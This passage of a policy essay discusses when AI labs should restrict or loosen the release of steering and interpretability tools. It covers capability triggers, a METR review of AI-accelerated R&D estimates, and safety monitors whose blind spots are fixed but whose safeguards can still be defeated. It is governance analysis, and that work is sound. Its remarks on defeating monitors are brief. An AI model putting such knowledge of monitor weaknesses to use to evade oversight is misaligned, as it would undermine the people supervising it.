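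A capability trigger ties the review to the danger itself. A laboratory might agree to reconsider all its steering tools once any open-weight model passes a certain test of hacking or biology. People may disagree about whether the trigger has been met. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its own research less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a private version, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

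A trigger would work better if outsiders could run its test and someone other than the laboratory decided when a model had passed. It should also go off early. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, so a trigger based on closed models would give a committee roughly that much time before anyone could download something similar.

A trigger cannot restrict a file that is already on thousands of computers, but a laboratory can move unreleased follow-up work to a stricter tier. For example, a team that trained a natural language autoencoder for a much stronger open-weight model would assess that autoencoder afresh rather than rely on Anthropic's earlier release. The assessment might still favour publication, particularly if agents could easily train the same thing from the public code. One drawback of this rule is that careful teams stop building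 openly on their own work while less careful teams continue.

Restrictions should also loosen when the reason for them no longer applies. The clearest case is a working defence, such as a monitor that a developer has retrained and confirmed no longer has its old blind spot. A committee should ask for a measured improvement, since a safeguard that takes 40 times as long to defeat may still be defeated within a day. It should also ask whether the defence covers copies people already have, which is usually not the case for open-weight models. For a tool tied to an older open-weight model, the committee may instead have to wait until better models make the tool useless to misusers.
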